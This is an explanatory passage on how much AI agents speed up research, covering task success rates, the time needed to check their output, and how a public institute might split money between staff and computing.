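AI agents now do some of the work that a programme would once have hired people to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement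 may come from better choice of tasks rather than better agents.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

How much time this saves depends on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose a scientist gives an agent ten tasks that would each take a person three hours. At a success rate of 46%, the agent saves about 14 hours of work. If checking takes half an hour per task, the scientist spends five hours on it and comes out nearly nine hours ahead. If checking takes an hour and a half, it uses up 15 hours and the agent has made things slower. The break-even point is

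0.46 × 3 hours ≈ 83 minutes of checking per task

Agents should therefore help most with jobs such as running the same test on fifty models, where mistakes are easy to spot. They will help less with judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. Checking results can take a lot of work even in mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

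Access to good agents can still be worth a lot of staff. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months with the company's best agents. If the same trade held for a public institute with 200 posts, it would do no worse over those months with 120 people and the agents. That probably overstates the agents' value to a public institute, because OpenAI's staff build models for a living and were answering a hypothetical question. Some of them also complained about the agents' research judgment. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

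A public programme would need experienced people for the same jobs, and enough computing power for them to work well. It should also train junior scientists, even where an agent could do their work more cheaply, or it will eventually run out of people who can check the agents. Directors should be able to move money between salaries and computing each year, because no fixed split is likely to stay right for long. Fortune (2026) reported that the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was just over $600 a day in August, and by October it had risen to $2,400.

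The companies will keep some advantage whatever the split. Zach Mink, who writes for The Rundown AI, points out that they get powerful models early and can afford to run them at large scale, which gives them time to work out how to use them. A public institute would get the same models later and would usually have to buy access from the companies it was studying. While investigating Anthropic, METR had free access to the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. For such sensitive work, an institute could run a downloadable model on its own machines. The model would be some months behind, but no company could see the data or cut off access.
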